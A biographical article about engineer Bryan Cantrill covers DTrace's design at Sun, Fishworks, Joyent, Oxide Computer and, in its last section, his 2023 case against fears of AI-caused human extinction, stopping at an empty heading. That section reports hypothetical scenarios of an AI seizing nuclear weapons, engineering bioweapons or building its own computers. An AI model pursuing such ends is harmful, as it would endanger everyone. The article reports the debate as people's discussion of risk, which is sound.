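# Bryan Cantrill: A Career from Sun Microsystems and DTrace to Oxide Computer Company and the AI Risk Debate

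## Brown University, Sun Microsystems and DTrace, to 2010

Bryan Cantrill, born in 1973, is an American software engineer who co-created DTrace, a tool for examining computer systems while they run. He co-founded Oxide Computer Company in 2019 and is now its chief technology officer. Since 2023, he has publicly disputed the claim that AI may drive humanity extinct, arguing from his own experience as an operating-systems engineer that engineering takes more than intelligence.

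Cantrill studied computer science at Brown University in Rhode Island and graduated in 1996, magna cum laude and with honours according to a biography from USENIX, an association of systems programmers and researchers. He spent two summers at QNX Software Systems, an operating-system company, working on its kernel, the core of an operating system that allocates processor time, memory and devices to programs. With Thomas Doeppner, who taught at Brown, he wrote a 1996 paper on ThreadMon, a tool for monitoring the performance of programs that carry on several strands of work at once. Observing software as it runs later became his main subject. In 2026, responding to warnings about AI, Cantrill described how his youthful mistakes had caused unjustified panic among less technical peers (Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged “bryan-cantrill”*).

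Cantrill's two later co-authors, Mike Shapiro (class of 1996) and Adam Leventhal (class of 2001), also came from Brown. Leventhal's connection with Cantrill came through BattleTris, a two-player Tetris that Cantrill had written in the summer of 1993. Each player earns money and spends it on weapons that spoil the other's board. Cantrill and his suitemates rebuilt the game for a software engineering course the next spring, and later students kept playing it. In March 1999 Leventhal wrote to Cantrill and Shapiro, by then both at Sun Microsystems, to invite them to a BattleTris tournament. Cantrill could not go, but he recounted in *A portentous reunion* (2026) that he talked Leventhal into an internship at Sun and then a job.

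Cantrill interviewed at Sun, a Californian maker of workstations and servers, in February 1996. He wanted to work on kernels, but not particularly for Sun. In *Good-bye, Sun* (2010), he recalled that his first conversation with the engineer Jeff Bonwick changed his mind within moments. He joined Bonwick that year in the performance group for Solaris, Sun's Unix operating system.

### Faults that appear only in production

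A production system is a computer doing real work for real users, so engineers can't stop it or slow it down to debug it. Some faults appear only on such machines, under loads that no laboratory can fully reproduce. The obvious remedy is tracing, which means recording events inside the software as they happen, but Cantrill (2004) wrote in *Some prehistory* that software can't be observed without making it slower.

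The usual way to let programmers record every call to a function is to put a check at the top of the function that tests whether tracing is on. The processor then has to load a value from memory, compare it and branch on every call, even when tracing is off. The delay is unnoticeable in one function, but checks in every function of an operating system would make it too slow to ship. Programmers therefore keep the checks in a slower debugging version and compile them out of the version they sell, which means they can't use them to trace the software their customers run.

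When the fast version has a problem at a customer's site, running the slow one there means downtime and risk, so engineers try to reproduce the problem in the laboratory. But they reproduce a symptom, which unrelated faults can share. Cantrill compared this to diagnosing a patient with a fever. The developers work until their test machine has a fever too, find that it has influenza, and prescribe rest, while the production machine has cerebral malaria.

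Sun's engineers already had good tools for examining the kernel's saved memory after it panicked, that is, halted on a fatal error. In their late 1999 slides, *Dynamic Tracing and Instrumentation*, Cantrill and Shapiro (2008) pointed out that this was little help when a machine was merely slow, or failed for a moment and recovered. Engineers could force a panic, but that was hardly acceptable on a customer's live server.

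*Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* (Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal, 2004) reviewed existing tools for altering a running kernel, some of which were dangerous. Users of DProbes, which began on IBM's OS/2 and later moved to Linux, could crash the machine by specifying the wrong location in the code. Kerninst posed a similar risk on Sun's SPARC processors. The Linux Trace Toolkit relied on ordinary checks, and its designers provided only about 45 events to limit the overhead. No existing tool met both of the conditions the three set for their own: it had to add no overhead when tracing was off, and users had to be unable to crash the system by mistake when tracing was on.

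Cantrill recalled in *DTrace at 21* (2024) that late in 2001 they asked Sun to let two engineers work on nothing else for six months, rather than trying to schedule the whole project. Based on the results, Sun gave them a third engineer, Leventhal, who joined shortly after an internal presentation in March 2002.

They merged DTrace into Solaris on 3 September 2003. The morning before, they had learned that the new kernel hung at start-up on the oldest machines Sun still supported, with no error message and no way to enter the debugger. Cantrill (2008), in *Happy 5th Birthday, DTrace!*, called those 24 hours the most harrowing of his career. He removed DTrace code from one copy while Shapiro added print statements to another. Only the fast version of the kernel failed, while the debugging version started normally, a version of the problem DTrace was meant to end. They took more than six hours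 to find the cause. While tidying some old drivers, they had moved the line that starts an input or output operation into a section that the compiler included only in debugging builds.

In the announcement, *Houston, Tranquility Base here*, Cantrill (2003) listed 23 months of work by three engineers, 54,644 lines in new source files, 774 regression tests and 252 pages of documentation, all of which the engineers had written themselves.

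### How DTrace works

DTrace leaves software unmodified until someone has a question about how it is running. It then changes the running code in place to collect the relevant data, and restores the code afterwards.

A probe is a point in the software where DTrace can take a reading, such as the entry to a kernel function. Providers, which are kernel modules separate from the central framework, insert the probes, and each provider implements one method of instrumentation. Cantrill and colleagues had written twelve providers. One offers a probe at the start and end of nearly every kernel function, which amounts to more than 25,000 probes on even the smallest system. Another covers system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Each probe's name consists of its provider, module, function and event.

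Listing a probe does not change the system. When a user enables one, the provider rewrites the code at that spot. On SPARC, the function provider replaces a single instruction with a jump to a short routine, which passes control to DTrace, executes the displaced instruction and returns. On x86, it inserts an instruction that triggers a trap, and the trap handler emulates the replaced instruction. Probes of this kind add no overhead while they are disabled.

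The authors slightly qualified their claim of zero overhead for probes that programmers place in the source code by hand. Each of these probes leaves a do-nothing instruction in the code, and the compiler has to arrange the processor's registers as though a function call might happen there. They had put more than 150 such probes into Solaris and could measure no slowdown, even with tests they had designed to expose one.

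Users say what should happen at a probe in D, a small language that follows C in its expressions and the text-processing language AWK in its layout. Here is a complete program from the 2004 paper:

```
syscall::write:entry
/execname == "sshd"/
{
        @[arg0] = quantize(arg2);
}
```

The first line names the probe: the system-call provider, any module (the blank between the colons), the function `write`, at entry. It fires whenever any program on the machine asks the kernel to write data. The second line, between slashes, is the predicate, a condition that must hold before DTrace does anything further. Here the program must be `sshd`, which handles remote logins. DTrace discards all other writes immediately, so nobody has to store and filter them later. The braces enclose the action. `arg0` is the number of the open file or connection that `sshd` is writing to, and `arg2` is the size of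 the write in bytes. The `@` sign marks an aggregation, a running summary, here with a separate entry for each value of `arg0`. `quantize` sorts the sizes into bands that double in width. In the paper's example, 199 of the 226 writes to file number 5 were between 1,024 and 2,047 bytes.

Older tools would have recorded every write and left the summing to a second program. DTrace does the summing in the kernel as the data arrive, and it can do so because it limits itself to functions with a particular property. For sets of data x₀ to xₙ, an aggregating function f satisfies

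f(f(x₀) ∪ f(x₁) ∪ … ∪ f(xₙ)) = f(x₀ ∪ x₁ ∪ … ∪ xₙ)

For some functions, summarising parts of the data and then summarising those results gives the same answer as summarising everything at once. The maximum is one such function. If one processor has seen 1, 2 and 9 and another has seen 3, 4 and 5, the larger of 9 and 5 is the maximum of all six numbers. A count also works, provided the second step adds the partial counts. The median does not, because the two groups have medians of 2 and 4, whose midpoint is 3, while the median of all six numbers is 3.5. When a function has this property, each processor can keep its own partial result and discard each reading after using it to update that result. Processors then do not contend for a shared table, and storage does not grow with the number of events.

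The user's program runs inside the kernel, where an ordinary bug can crash the machine. In *DTrace Safety*, Cantrill (2005) ranked safety as the most fundamental of the design's principles. A compiler turns the D program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine in the kernel interprets one at a time. When the program is loaded, the kernel checks its instructions and its references to registers and variables. It accepts only forward jumps, which rules out loops and ensures that the program finishes. The authors had not found the lack of loops to be a serious limitation.

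Other errors can be detected only while the program runs. The virtual machine blocks division by zero and reads from addresses that belong to hardware devices, because reading a device register can change what the device does. DTrace has no safe way to check beforehand whether a read is from memory that does not exist, so it lets the hardware fault happen. The kernel's fault handler, modified for DTrace, recognises the fault, sets a flag and steps past the offending instruction. The virtual machine then finds the flag, abandons that action and reports the error to the user. Programs cannot write to kernel memory, and the few actions that alter the system, such as stopping a process, need special privileges.

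The authors called all this "absolutely safe." That description covers users' mistakes but not errors in DTrace's own code, as had become clear the night before the merger.

### The stock ticker

The three chose to publish their diagnosis of a sluggish server in Broomfield, Colorado, which had 10 processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and about 170 users working through desktop terminals. A standard monitoring tool showed a great many cross-calls, which are requests by one processor for another to do something, but could not show where they came from.

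A one-clause D program counted cross-calls by application and pointed to the X servers, the programs that draw each user's screen. A second counted them by system call and showed that nearly all came from the call that releases memory. A third showed that six of the 170 X servers were doing most of the matching allocation, with about 1,700 to 1,950 requests each, while others nearby in the list had fewer than 70. A fourth recorded the chain of functions behind each request and showed that the X servers were creating and destroying images held in memory. An X server wakes the program it has just served, so to find which programs were ordering the images, the authors counted which ones woke up straight after an allocation. A stock-ticker applet had the highest count at 6,399, followed by a program with 549.

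Each of the six running tickers was creating and destroying a resource-intensive graphics object a hundred times a second. When the engineers stopped all six, cross-calls fell by 64 per cent, involuntary switches between tasks by 35 per cent, time spent in the kernel by 27 per cent and time in user programs by 37 per cent. The tickers did very little of the work themselves but caused other programs to do it, so a tool that examined one process at a time would have missed them.

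Early users outside Sun told similar stories. Jarod Jenson of the Houston firm Aeysis, the first customer to try DTrace, told The Register about a function that an application called several million times a second (*Sun delivers Unix shocker with DTrace*, 2004). People had studied the program for years with traditional tools. Jenson traced every machine instruction in the function and found that it took a short cut 5,492 times for every time it did not. Splitting off the short cut made the program 47 per cent faster, after a little over five minutes' work. Jenson said that in another case, a room full of kernel engineers would each have had a plausible theory but no data.

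Cantrill made a similar point in *Some prehistory*, writing that correct and efficient software had eluded "even very bright people". He and Jenson were talking about debugging, not AI, but nineteen years later he brought to the AI risk debate the same idea that cleverness cannot replace looking at the actual machine.

### Authors, ports and honours

Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal were jointly credited with DTrace, and their individual contributions have to be inferred. Cantrill and Shapiro drafted the idea in 1999 and began the work. Cantrill's contribution is clearest in the kernel. He once remarked that only two people understood some of the in-kernel code, himself and "Jonathan", presumably Jonathan Adams, the colleague who had reviewed the 11,000 or more lines of in-kernel code. Shapiro had already written the debugger that Sun's engineers used for post-mortems, and he narrowed down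 the start-up failure in September 2003. The plan at first covered only the kernel. The extension to ordinary programs came with Leventhal, who explained the provider that traces them in a 2005 talk, *Under the Hood*.

Sun released the source code in January 2005, making DTrace the first part of Solaris to become open source. Cantrill considers this lucky and believes DTrace would have died had it stayed proprietary. John Birrell ported it to FreeBSD. Apple built it into Mac OS X 10.5, and versions followed for NetBSD, Linux and QNX, the system Cantrill had worked on during his student summers. DTrace also remains part of illumos, the open-source descendant of Solaris. Microsoft released a preview for Windows 10 in 2019 and includes DTrace as a built-in tool in Windows Server 2025. The implementations vary, and the Linux port now relies on eBPF, Linux's own mechanism for running small checked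 programs in the kernel.

The honours began in 2005, when MIT Technology Review put Cantrill on its TR35 list of innovators under 35. Its entry, *Bryan Cantrill* (2005), said that administrators had been "running blind", spending days on faults that DTrace let them start fixing in minutes. The same year, the trade magazine InfoWorld gave him an innovator's award for DTrace, an award listed in his DockerCon speaker's biography, *Bryan Cantrill* (2015). In September 2006 all three DTrace engineers won the gold prize in the Wall Street Journal's Technology Innovation Awards, chosen from more than 600 applications. *Brown CS Alums Win WSJ Innovation Award* (Tarbox, 2006) reprinted the newspaper's explanation that DTrace could locate a problem quickly, even deep in a complex system, while the software kept running. The three won the Software Tools User Group award in 2008. USENIX (2008) credited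 "the DTrace Three" with broadening the view into live systems, and cited DTrace's ports to other operating systems as evidence of good design. The winners gave the prize money to USENIX's programmes for pre-college students.

### Fishworks and the departure from Oracle

By October 2005 Cantrill and Shapiro wanted a new problem to work on. They were particularly annoyed that Sun had no share of the market for network-attached storage, the self-contained boxes that serve files to other computers, even though it had invented NFS, the standard way for Unix machines to share files over a network, and owned ZFS, an advanced file system. They concluded that a software department could not fix the problem alone, and took the idea to Greg Papadopoulos, Sun's chief technology officer. They expected a task force, but according to Cantrill's *Fishworks* (2008), Papadopoulos stood up and exclaimed "let's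 do it!"

The two listed on a whiteboard what Sun lacked and noticed that almost none of it was specific to storage. Any special-purpose machine could use browser-based management, clustering, e-mail alerts and upgrades that an administrator could undo. They decided to build a general kit for such appliances and to use it first for storage. Shapiro came up with the name Fishworks, from "fully-integrated software and hardware". The group started on 15 February 2006, with Leventhal among its first members.

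Its first products, the Sun Storage 7110, 7210 and 7410, went on sale in November 2008. Sun sold these machines, the 7000 series, as finished appliances running Solaris and ZFS, so customers did not have to assemble a server, disks and software. Oracle, which later bought Sun, reported in 2015 that the line had passed a billion dollars in revenue.

Cantrill designed the analytics, the part he was proudest of. He wrote *Analytics in the Sun 7000 Series* with Brendan Gregg, who had described his first DTrace scripts to The Register in 2004, as an outside user in Sydney, before joining the team. They explained that storage administrators could not answer questions as basic as "What am I serving and to whom?", so any application delay could be blamed on the storage. DTrace could answer such questions, but only if the administrator could write D. The group built a browser interface that didn't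 require D, though it gave up some of the language's flexibility. As Gregg showed in *Heat Map Analytics* (2009), an administrator began with an empty worksheet, clicked to add a statistic such as file operations over NFS, and chose from a menu how to break it down. DTrace gathered the data on the live machine.

The software displayed latency, the time each operation took, as a heat map. Time ran from left to right and latency from bottom to top, with colour showing how many operations fell at each point. Quick reads from memory and slow reads from disk form separate bands on a heat map, whereas a line graph of the average would blend them. In *Fishworks Analytics*, Bray (2008), a Sun employee, wrote that anyone whose application depended on storage performance needed this software or something like it. Bray called the review "an unqualified rave".

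Oracle completed its purchase of Sun in January 2010, and on 25 July Cantrill announced that he was leaving. He said he wanted to try something new, this time outside the company. In his farewell, he wrote affectionately about colleagues and customers and thanked Sun for backing Fishworks. He did not mention Oracle, and his harsher account of why Sun failed came later. Leventhal announced his departure in August and Shapiro in October, so within three months Oracle had lost all three of DTrace's creators.

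## Joyent and the founding of Oxide, 2010 to 2026

In 2005 a fast-growing startup was running its servers on OpenSolaris, the open-source release of Solaris, and wanted to buy Sun's hardware. Sun had given the software away in the hope of such sales. But the startup struggled to get anyone at Sun to answer the phone, and the person who finally did tried to sell it the wrong product. The founders then filled in a web form at Dell in the middle of the night, and Steve, Dell's local account executive, rang back the next morning. They had leased servers in the data centre in under two weeks, and reckoned that Steve had done 95 per cent of the work.

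*What Sun got wrong* (Cantrill, 2026) retells a story from a blog post that the startup Joyent published in March 2006. Sun's strategy had worked, but it had still lost the sale to Joyent. Cantrill remembered his heart sinking as he read the post in some abandoned Sun offices, just after Fishworks had started. He concluded that Sun "had become bored with the mechanics of running a business". One lost customer is weak evidence for why a company of Sun's size failed, but Cantrill offered the line as a summary of a longer analysis from 2011, which he still stands by. He joined Joyent in 2010. Joyent also hired Steve Tuck, the salesman in the story, and the two of them started Oxide in 2019.

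### Joyent and illumos

Joyent rented out computing power over the internet in competition with Amazon. It announced Cantrill as vice president of engineering on 28 July 2010, three days after his farewell to Sun, and put him in charge of its operating-system work. In *Hello Joyent!*, Cantrill (2010) named "DTrace for the cloud" as one of the problems that attracted him. He wanted to know how to combine and keep data from a cloud provider's thousands of machines while still letting an engineer ask a new question on the spot. Few other providers seemed interested. In March 2011 Joyent announced Cloud Analytics, which ran DTrace across many servers and drew the results in a browser, much as the Fishworks software had done for one storage machine.

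Joyent's servers ran SmartOS, its own version of illumos. Cantrill's team added KVM, a component from Linux that lets one computer run several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and Joyent released the result as open source in August 2011. Cantrill became chief technology officer in April 2014. That November, he announced that Joyent had also open-sourced SmartDataCenter, the software that managed its data centres, and Manta, its storage service. As with DTrace, being open source helped the software continue after its original maker lost interest in it. Another company, MNX Solutions, took over SmartOS and SmartDataCenter (by then called Triton) in 2022, after Joyent had stopped selling cloud services.

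illumos was also the subject of Cantrill's best-known talk, *Fork Yeah!*, which he gave at a USENIX conference in December 2011. Oracle had stopped publishing the Solaris source code the year before, and Cantrill told the audience how former Sun engineers and others had carried on without it. He warned them not to attribute human feelings to Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive. A lawnmower will cut off a hand that someone sticks into it, he said, but it doesn't hate the hand.

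People still repeat the joke comparing Oracle to a lawnmower, but it explains little about the company because it fits opposite decisions equally well. Oracle kept paying a Solaris team for years, then laid off most of it in September 2017. Cantrill has also compared Oracle's behaviour to that of the Nazis, a grotesque comparison for a company whose offence was to close some source code and chase revenue.

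### The quarrels over Node.js

Joyent's other attraction in 2010 was Node.js, which runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, on servers. Its inventor, Ryan Dahl, had just joined the company. A Node.js program handles one event at a time and doesn't wait for a disk or a network reply, so programmers can write ordinary step-by-step code that still serves many users at once. Cantrill thought Node.js could do for Joyent what Java had done for Sun.

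In November 2013 a contributor proposed replacing a masculine pronoun with a neutral one in the documentation of libuv, the library that handles input and output for Node.js. Ben Noordhuis, one of the main maintainers, rejected the change as trivial. A Joyent employee accepted it anyway, and Noordhuis undid it. On 30 November Cantrill responded in *The Power of a Pronoun* that rejecting such a change was a firing offence, and that Noordhuis would have lost his job that morning had he worked for Joyent.

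Noordhuis, who worked for another company and was not a native English speaker, said the distinction seemed academic to him. Within days he stepped back from the project. Critics thought a public threat of dismissal was disproportionate, particularly from the company that controlled Node.js. They also brought up a 1996 message in which Cantrill had answered a long technical argument from the Linux developer David Miller with "Have you ever kissed a girl?" In a 2015 discussion of Noordhuis's departure, Cantrill called that reply stupid, said he regretted it, and noted that people were still citing it decades later.

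By then Joyent was losing the argument about Node.js itself. Its engineers had written SmartDataCenter largely in JavaScript, and Cantrill described the problems on the Software Engineering Radio episode *Bryan Cantrill on the Data Center Control Plane*. If a programmer misspells a property name, JavaScript doesn't report an error. The mistake goes unnoticed until that line runs, perhaps months later in production, and it may then cause a failure somewhere else. It was also hard to tell a programmer's mistake from an ordinary operating problem such as a full disk. Joyent built tools to reconstruct JavaScript objects from the saved memory of a crashed program, for the kind of post-mortem that Sun's kernel engineers relied on, but most JavaScript developers had no use for them.

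Other contributors to Node.js thought Joyent was holding the project back, and in 2014 they started a rival version, io.js. Joyent handed Node.js to an independent foundation the following year. In 2017 the organiser of a Node.js conference asked Cantrill to give the keynote. Cantrill replied that he had nothing nice to say, and the organiser told him that was the reason to do it.

Cantrill argued in the talk that people should choose software by the values of those who build it. He said the Node.js community would always choose making the language approachable over rigour, though nobody there disliked rigour. He then asked the audience what had happened in 2014. They answered "io.js", and he put up a message from TJ Holowaychuk, the most prolific contributor, who had left for the Go language before the io.js split. Cantrill recalled with pleasure the gasp it drew. Holowaychuk's departure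 shows that Cantrill wasn't alone in his complaints, but not that the people who stayed were wrong, since most of them weren't writing the software that runs data centres.

### Unikernels

A unikernel is a program combined with only the parts of an operating system it needs, so it can run on a virtual machine without a separate operating system. In January 2016 Docker, the leading company in software containers, bought a firm that made unikernels. Cantrill published *Unikernels are unfit for production* the next day. He doubted the claims about their speed and security, but his main objection was that nobody could debug them. A unikernel has no separate processes, so when the program fails, an engineer can't log in and run the usual tools, including DTrace, and can only restart it. Cantrill had a commercial interest because Joyent sold a competing way of running containers, but he had been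 making the same objection since his time at Sun.

The idea of unikernels has come back with AI. Huntley (2026) argued in *unikernels were hard. key word: were.* that they used to be hard because developers had to write every missing library by hand, and that AI models can now do this. In one of his examples, Justin Cormack, who had worked on an early unikernel system, had an AI agent rewrite a tool for creating file systems. In a few hours, the agent produced a version whose output matched the original's byte for byte. Huntley also pointed out that an attacker who breaks into a unikernel finds no shell to type commands into. Cormack replied that people are vague about such security gains, because memory bugs remain exploitable.

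This is a good answer to the complaint that unikernels are hard to build, but Cantrill's complaint was about what happens after one fails. The missing shell that keeps attackers out also keeps out the engineer trying to diagnose the failure. AI may help with diagnosis too, but only if the people building a unikernel include some way to observe it.

### Samsung's data centres

Samsung bought Joyent in June 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the startup had raised about $126 million in total. According to Cantrill, Samsung was spending an enormous amount on public cloud services and had decided it needed its own infrastructure. It could not find a product for running a cloud in its own buildings, so it bought a company that knew how to make one.

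Joyent then bought far more hardware than it ever had, much of it from Dell, and faults that its engineers had seen once or twice became routine. In one data centre, some disk operations took far longer than anywhere else. The engineers studied the database workload for a long time before Cantrill thought to check the drives' firmware version and discovered that Toshiba had made the drives. Dell had substituted them for the usual model, and a fault in their firmware made them stop responding to reads for about 2.7 seconds at a time.

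Cantrill told Software Engineering Radio about another company's servers, which had broken temperature sensors. The manufacturer worked around this by setting fan speed based on the current going into the processor. One customer's workload drew current in bursts too brief to heat the chip but frequent enough to keep the fans at full speed. This wasted about 100 watts per server, and the customer found the cause only after a long investigation.

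In both cases the fault was in firmware that the customer could not read or change. Vendors would tell Cantrill that he was the only customer seeing the problem, and he came to think they were often telling the truth. Google, Amazon and the other companies large enough to see such faults constantly had stopped buying standard servers and designed their own, which they rented out but did not sell.

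In June 2019, Tuck announced in *Upcoming Changes to Our Cloud Business* (2019) that Joyent would close its public cloud to concentrate on very large users such as Samsung. Cantrill left on 31 July. In *Ex-Joyeur* (2019), he wrote that Joyent had often been ahead of the market, which was "as much of a curse as a blessing".

### The founding of Oxide

Cantrill and Tuck founded Oxide with Jessie Frazelle, an engineer who had worked on Docker, the Go language and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Frazelle had spent a year talking to companies that ran their own data centres and found that nearly all of them were struggling. They had good reasons not to move to the public cloud, including security, delay and cost, but no vendor was serving them well. Frazelle (2019) wrote in *Born in a Garage*, whose title refers to Frazelle's own garage, that the largest internet companies had "infrastructure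 privilege" and that Oxide would sell the same kind of infrastructure to everyone else.

*Initial boot sequence* (Tuck, Cantrill and Frazelle, 2019) announced Oxide on 1 December 2019, with Eclipse Ventures as lead investor. Tuck became chief executive and Frazelle chief product officer. Frazelle had left by August 2025, when Futuriom's *Oxide Scores $100M for On-Prem Cloud-Computing Rack* (2025) referred to the "then-CPO".

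### What is in the rack

Oxide sells a rack-scale computer, a whole cabinet designed as one machine. Cantrill told Software Engineering Radio that it has 32 compute sleds (servers that slide in like drawers) and two network switches. *Oxide Computer raises $445M to step up data center rack production* (Deutscher, 2026) lists 24 sleds, each with an AMD processor of up to 144 cores. A shelf of power supplies converts the incoming current once for the entire cabinet and feeds it to a metal bar down the back. Each sled connects to this bar and to the network as it slides in, so nobody has to connect a cable.

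Designing the whole cabinet allowed other savings. Oxide chose larger fans than ordinary servers have room for, and got the manufacturer to lower their minimum speed from 5,000 to 2,000 revolutions a minute. Cantrill (2023), in *The Cloud Computer*, recalled that while the rack was giving off 15 kilowatts of heat, an engineer testing it for radio interference asked whether it was on. The disadvantage of this design is that a customer can't start small, because a sled is useless without the rack.

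Most of the work went into software. When a customer asks for a virtual machine, the control plane chooses a sled, allocates storage, sets up a network, and handles any failures in those steps. Oxide includes it in the price, with no separate licences, and publishes the source code. One customer with a problem told Oxide he didn't need progress reports because he was already following the engineers' work online.

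Oxide also replaced the lowest layers, where Cantrill had been helpless at Samsung. An ordinary server contains a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller, which runs the fans and lets administrators restart the machine remotely. It usually has its own network and an old copy of Linux that the customer can't easily repair, and anyone who breaks into it controls the server. Oxide replaced it with a simpler processor of its own, running Hubris, a small operating system that its engineers wrote in Rust. They also removed the BIOS, the firmware that normally prepares a PC's hardware before the operating system starts, and had their own operating system do that job, which required AMD's help.

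Oxide's main operating system is a version of illumos. Cantrill insists that this was a real decision and not loyalty to Sun. He was more willing than usual to consider Linux, but his colleague Laura Abbott, who had come from the Linux company Red Hat, warned him against it. Linux is only a kernel, so Oxide would have had to assemble and maintain the rest of the system, whereas illumos came as a complete system that included DTrace and the ZFS file system.

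Oxide takes its name from the Rust programming language, and Cantrill's reasons for choosing Rust go back to his trouble with JavaScript. In Rust, a function that can fail returns a value that is either a result or an error, and the compiler requires the programmer to deal with the possible error before using the result. Programmers have to think harder while they write, but the people running the software have fewer surprises. In September 2026, Cantrill gave a keynote about the language at RustConf in Montreal, *Rust, In Sickness & In Health* (2026).

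Oxide shipped its first rack on 30 June 2023, as Slashdot's *Building a Better Server?* reported, after three and a half years in which hardware faults had nearly put the company out of business more than once. The product went on general sale that October. Slashdot named Idaho National Laboratory among the first customers and put the team at 60 people. Cantrill says customers can create virtual machines within hours of the rack's arrival, whereas assembling equipment from several vendors can take months.

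### One salary and two podcasts

Everyone at Oxide, including the founders, earns the same salary, except some sales staff, who take a lower base salary and earn commission. Cantrill explained the policy in *Compensation as a reflection of values* in March 2021, when the salary was $175,000, and the company added the sales exception later. Oxide has otherwise kept the policy as it has grown. In *He pays every one of his 150 employees the exact same salary*, a November 2026 interview on Product Market Fit Show, Tuck says the policy covers support, finance and engineering, and argues that it prevents office politics and attracts good people.

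The founders began a podcast, *On the Metal*, before they had a product, recording conversations with veteran engineers in Frazelle's garage. Since 2021 Cantrill has hosted a second, *Oxide and Friends*, with Adam Leventhal, his co-author on DTrace. It airs live, usually on Mondays, and the hosts often discuss things that have gone wrong at the company. A July 2023 episode covered the "false starts, blind alleys, and failed tests" behind the first shipment (Oxide, 2023). Tuck credits podcasting with bringing in engineers and customers. Cantrill has also used it to discuss his views on AI.

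### Profit, and demand from AI

By July 2025 Oxide had raised $89 million over nearly six years. It then raised $100 million in a single round led by Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund, according to Verdict's *Oxide Computer secures $100m in Series B* (2025). Existing investors put in another $200 million in February 2026. In *Our $200M Series C*, Cantrill and Tuck (2026) wrote that the business didn't need the money. They took it because customers kept asking how they could be sure that a bigger company wouldn't buy Oxide, as had happened to many promising suppliers. They wrote that the round had "entirely de-risked capital going forward".

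Eight months later they raised $445 million more. *Our $445M Series D* (Cantrill and Tuck, 2026) opened with the news that Oxide had paid income tax in the spring, because selling computers had produced a taxable profit. Even so, the number of orders could leave the growing company short of cash, because it has to pay for components and manufacturing long before a customer pays for a rack. The founders thought they could cover their existing orders but, without the new money, would have had to be careful about accepting more. Eclipse led the round, and AMD joined as a strategic investor.

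Tuck said that Oxide had increased its manufacturing capacity twentyfold in a year and still couldn't keep up with demand. By November it was sold out six months ahead. Nexithon Technologies' *Oxide's $445M Series D* (2026) reported a valuation of $6 billion, nearly four times the $1.62 billion that the share-trading company Forge gives for the previous round in February.

It is hard to tell how much of Oxide's growth comes from AI. HedgeCo.Net's *Oxide Computer Raised a $445 Million Series D Led by Eclipse* (2026) reported that the company attributes its growth to AI agents increasing demand for systems that businesses can own and control, but Cantrill and Tuck didn't mention AI in their post about the round. The customers Futuriom listed in 2025 included CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, but also Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a large financial company. Oxide's rack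 doesn't contain graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models. Nexithon Technologies described this as a bet that agents will do much of their work on ordinary processors, though Deutscher reported that Oxide is planning a sled that can hold a graphics card.

Cantrill therefore has a financial interest in the growth of AI, which readers may fairly weigh when he dismisses fears about it. But he first argued against those fears in 2023, when Oxide had barely begun to ship racks.

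## The 2023 case against AI extinction fears

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued in Time magazine that six months was far too short. Cantrill was then trying to ship Oxide's first rack. He and Adam Leventhal had recently devoted a podcast episode to what GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, might do for programmers, and both were optimistic.

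Cantrill joined the argument about extinction after reading a Twitter post by Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur whose mockery of web3, the attempt to rebuild internet services on blockchains, had delighted Cantrill and his co-host, Leventhal. Shapira quoted Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video site Twitch, on how an AI might master programming, chip design, materials science and power distribution until it could build a better computer for itself. Cantrill and Leventhal (2023) replied on 26 June with *Okay, Doomer*, a 71-minute rant, four days before Oxide shipped its rack. Cantrill said that most such warnings were too vague to answer, but that this one was about building a computer, which he knew something about.

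He was just as annoyed with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose essay that month dismissed the fear of extinction along with any concern for AI ethics or safety. Leventhal and Cantrill wanted a position between the two and described themselves as bullish on AI.

Cantrill had also heard warnings like these before. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun, wrote in Wired that new technologies such as nanotechnology might make humans unnecessary in the future. Cantrill, who worked at Sun, had to calm his mother's book club. He also remembered the panic over the year 2000 bug, and complained that people who fear AI always compare it with nuclear weapons and never with the bug. The comparison is awkward for him, because one reason so little went wrong on 1 January 2000 is that programmers had spent years fixing the software.

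By October he had a more orderly argument. In *Intelligence is not Enough*, a talk at the Monktoberfest conference, Cantrill (2023) answered another tweet, this time from someone with libertarian leanings who had reluctantly come to support a pause. This person compared developing AI to giving everyone on Earth a nuclear weapon, and complained that nobody had offered a substantial counter-argument. Over the summer Cantrill had wondered whether the fear would pass and leave the talk "attacking a strawman". When the software news site The New Stack wrote about the talk that December, he said the opposite had happened, to his "surprise and dismay".

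### The argument

Reduced to its premises, the talk runs as follows.

1. To kill every human, an AI would have to make weapons.
2. Making a new weapon is engineering, which means working within the limits of physics and mathematics to produce something that did not exist before.
3. Engineering takes resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism, curiosity and hands-on experiment as well as intelligence.
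4. Computer programs lack these qualities, and have no "willpower, desire, or drive".

Cantrill concluded that AI can be useful to engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously", and that the risk of extinction is "de minimis", too small to worry about.

The first premise leaves out existing weapons. Cantrill listed three ways people imagine AI killing everyone. It could get hold of nuclear weapons, make a new bioweapon, or develop molecular nanotechnology, which means machines the size of molecules that could build or dismantle almost anything. He set nuclear weapons aside because serious people had been thinking about them since the start of the atomic age. On the podcast he called them cheating, since the AI would be "piggybacking on someone else's doomsday device". The rest of his argument doesn't apply to an AI that took over existing weapons, because it wouldn't need to engineer any,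 though excluding that case may be fair in a debate.

Cantrill didn't believe in nanotechnology. As a young man he had read a whole book about it before noticing that nobody had built any of the machines it described. He recommended the published debate between the chemist Richard Smalley, who thought such machines impossible, and K. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea. He also referred the audience to *Biohazard*, a book about the Soviet bioweapons programme, as evidence that such weapons are harder to make than people think.

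He also set aside the AI's motives, its lack of factories and how people would fight back, though he plainly thought the last was a strong point. At school he had intended to become an economist. Then, in a university lecture, another student refused to accept that one could study an economy by changing one thing and holding everything else constant. Cantrill was irritated at first but decided the student was right. He told Leventhal that people who predict doom make the same mistake when they assume that others won't change what they do. He had made it himself over the American housing bubble, when he correctly predicted a crash but was about five years early and hadn't allowed for how people would adapt.

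### Three faults at Oxide

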